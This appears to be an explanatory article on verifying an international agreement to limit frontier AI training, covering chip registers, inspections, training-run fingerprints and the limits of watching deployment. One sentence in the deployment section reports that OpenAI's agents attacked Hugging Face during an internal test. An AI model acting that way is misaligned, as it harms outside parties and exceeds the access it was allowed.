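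Most proposals for verification start with chips, because large training runs need many of them. An agreement might limit runs to 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which California's law starts to treat a model as a frontier model. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run of that size would take about 2.9 million chip-days. A data centre with 30,000 H100s could finish it in 97 days, while a secret site with 3,000 would need more than two and a half years. Inspectors therefore need to find only enough chips to rule out a large hidden cluster.

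**Chip accounting** would register each chip and require its owner to report its location. Inspectors could then check a random sample. If a country had declared 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1% of them, inspectors checking 300 serial numbers would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. Sampling would not detect chips missing from the register, such as smuggled chips or those Huawei made and never declared, so inspectors would also need factory records.

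This method is probably the closest to being ready for use, since manufacturers already keep serial numbers and governments already collect some export data. In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that could help customers confirm where their chips are. But automatic tracking is a sensitive subject in Beijing. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied building any. China would be unlikely to accept a tracking device that only Americans understood. Even a register kept honestly would reveal how much computing power each country has and where it is, which would help an enemy choose targets.

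**Data-centre inspection** would let inspectors confirm that the declared chips are there and see how they are connected. The connections matter because chips in small, separate groups are better suited to answering customers' questions than to training a frontier model. Arms control inspectors have decades of experience with comparable visits to missile bases and chemical plants, but there is no agreed procedure for AI, and the two governments are not both willing to try one.

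Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors could learn about the hardware, its weak points and perhaps the security systems around it. The Open Skies Treaty, which the United States and Russia have both left, offers one way to limit this. It allowed countries to photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors could similarly carry jointly approved instruments and leave their phones at the gate, while the hosts covered equipment unrelated to the agreement.

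**Monitoring of computing work** would check what chips are being used for. In a method that the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips would occasionally record a short mathematical fingerprint of the model they were training. The fingerprint reveals nothing by itself. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and they would repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. A developer that had secretly trained a larger model would have fingerprints it couldn't explain.

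Whoever repeats those parts of the run still needs the model's weights and some of its training data, which are a company's most valuable secrets. They might do the work on sealed machines that both governments had examined and that could report only whether the results match. But a partner that helped design the machines could plant a back door to steal the weights or make its own cheating look like compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders large rewards for finding flaws.

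They call methods for verifying the use of computing hardware "nascent" and note that the equipment would also have to resist physical tampering. Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run in their RAND report, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They identify six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers, so a cheat would have to defeat several at once. But they caution that many of the technologies still have to be built and tested against determined opponents.

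Limits on deployment raise a different problem because a model can be used without being released. If companies must test a model before offering it to the public, outsiders can see a release and ask for the results. But they can't see a company using an untested model inside its own offices, perhaps to write software or design its successor. Harm can occur without a release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so a small hidden site that couldn't train a frontier model might still run thousands of copies of a stolen one.

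Training limits also weaken with time. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, the secret site with 3,000 chips, which would need more than two and a half years to train the model today, could match it in about eight months if it started sixteen months from now. A treaty with a fixed computing limit would need regular revision, and each revision would reopen the argument about who is ahead.

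The two countries could still develop verification tools before they agree on any limit. In 1974, American and Soviet leaders signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but the United States didn't ratify it for years, largely because of doubts about verification. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, and the treaty came into force in 1990. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a shared research cluster could serve as a trial for verified computing. Engineers could run an old public model there on ordinary chips, then take turns trying to evade the checks.
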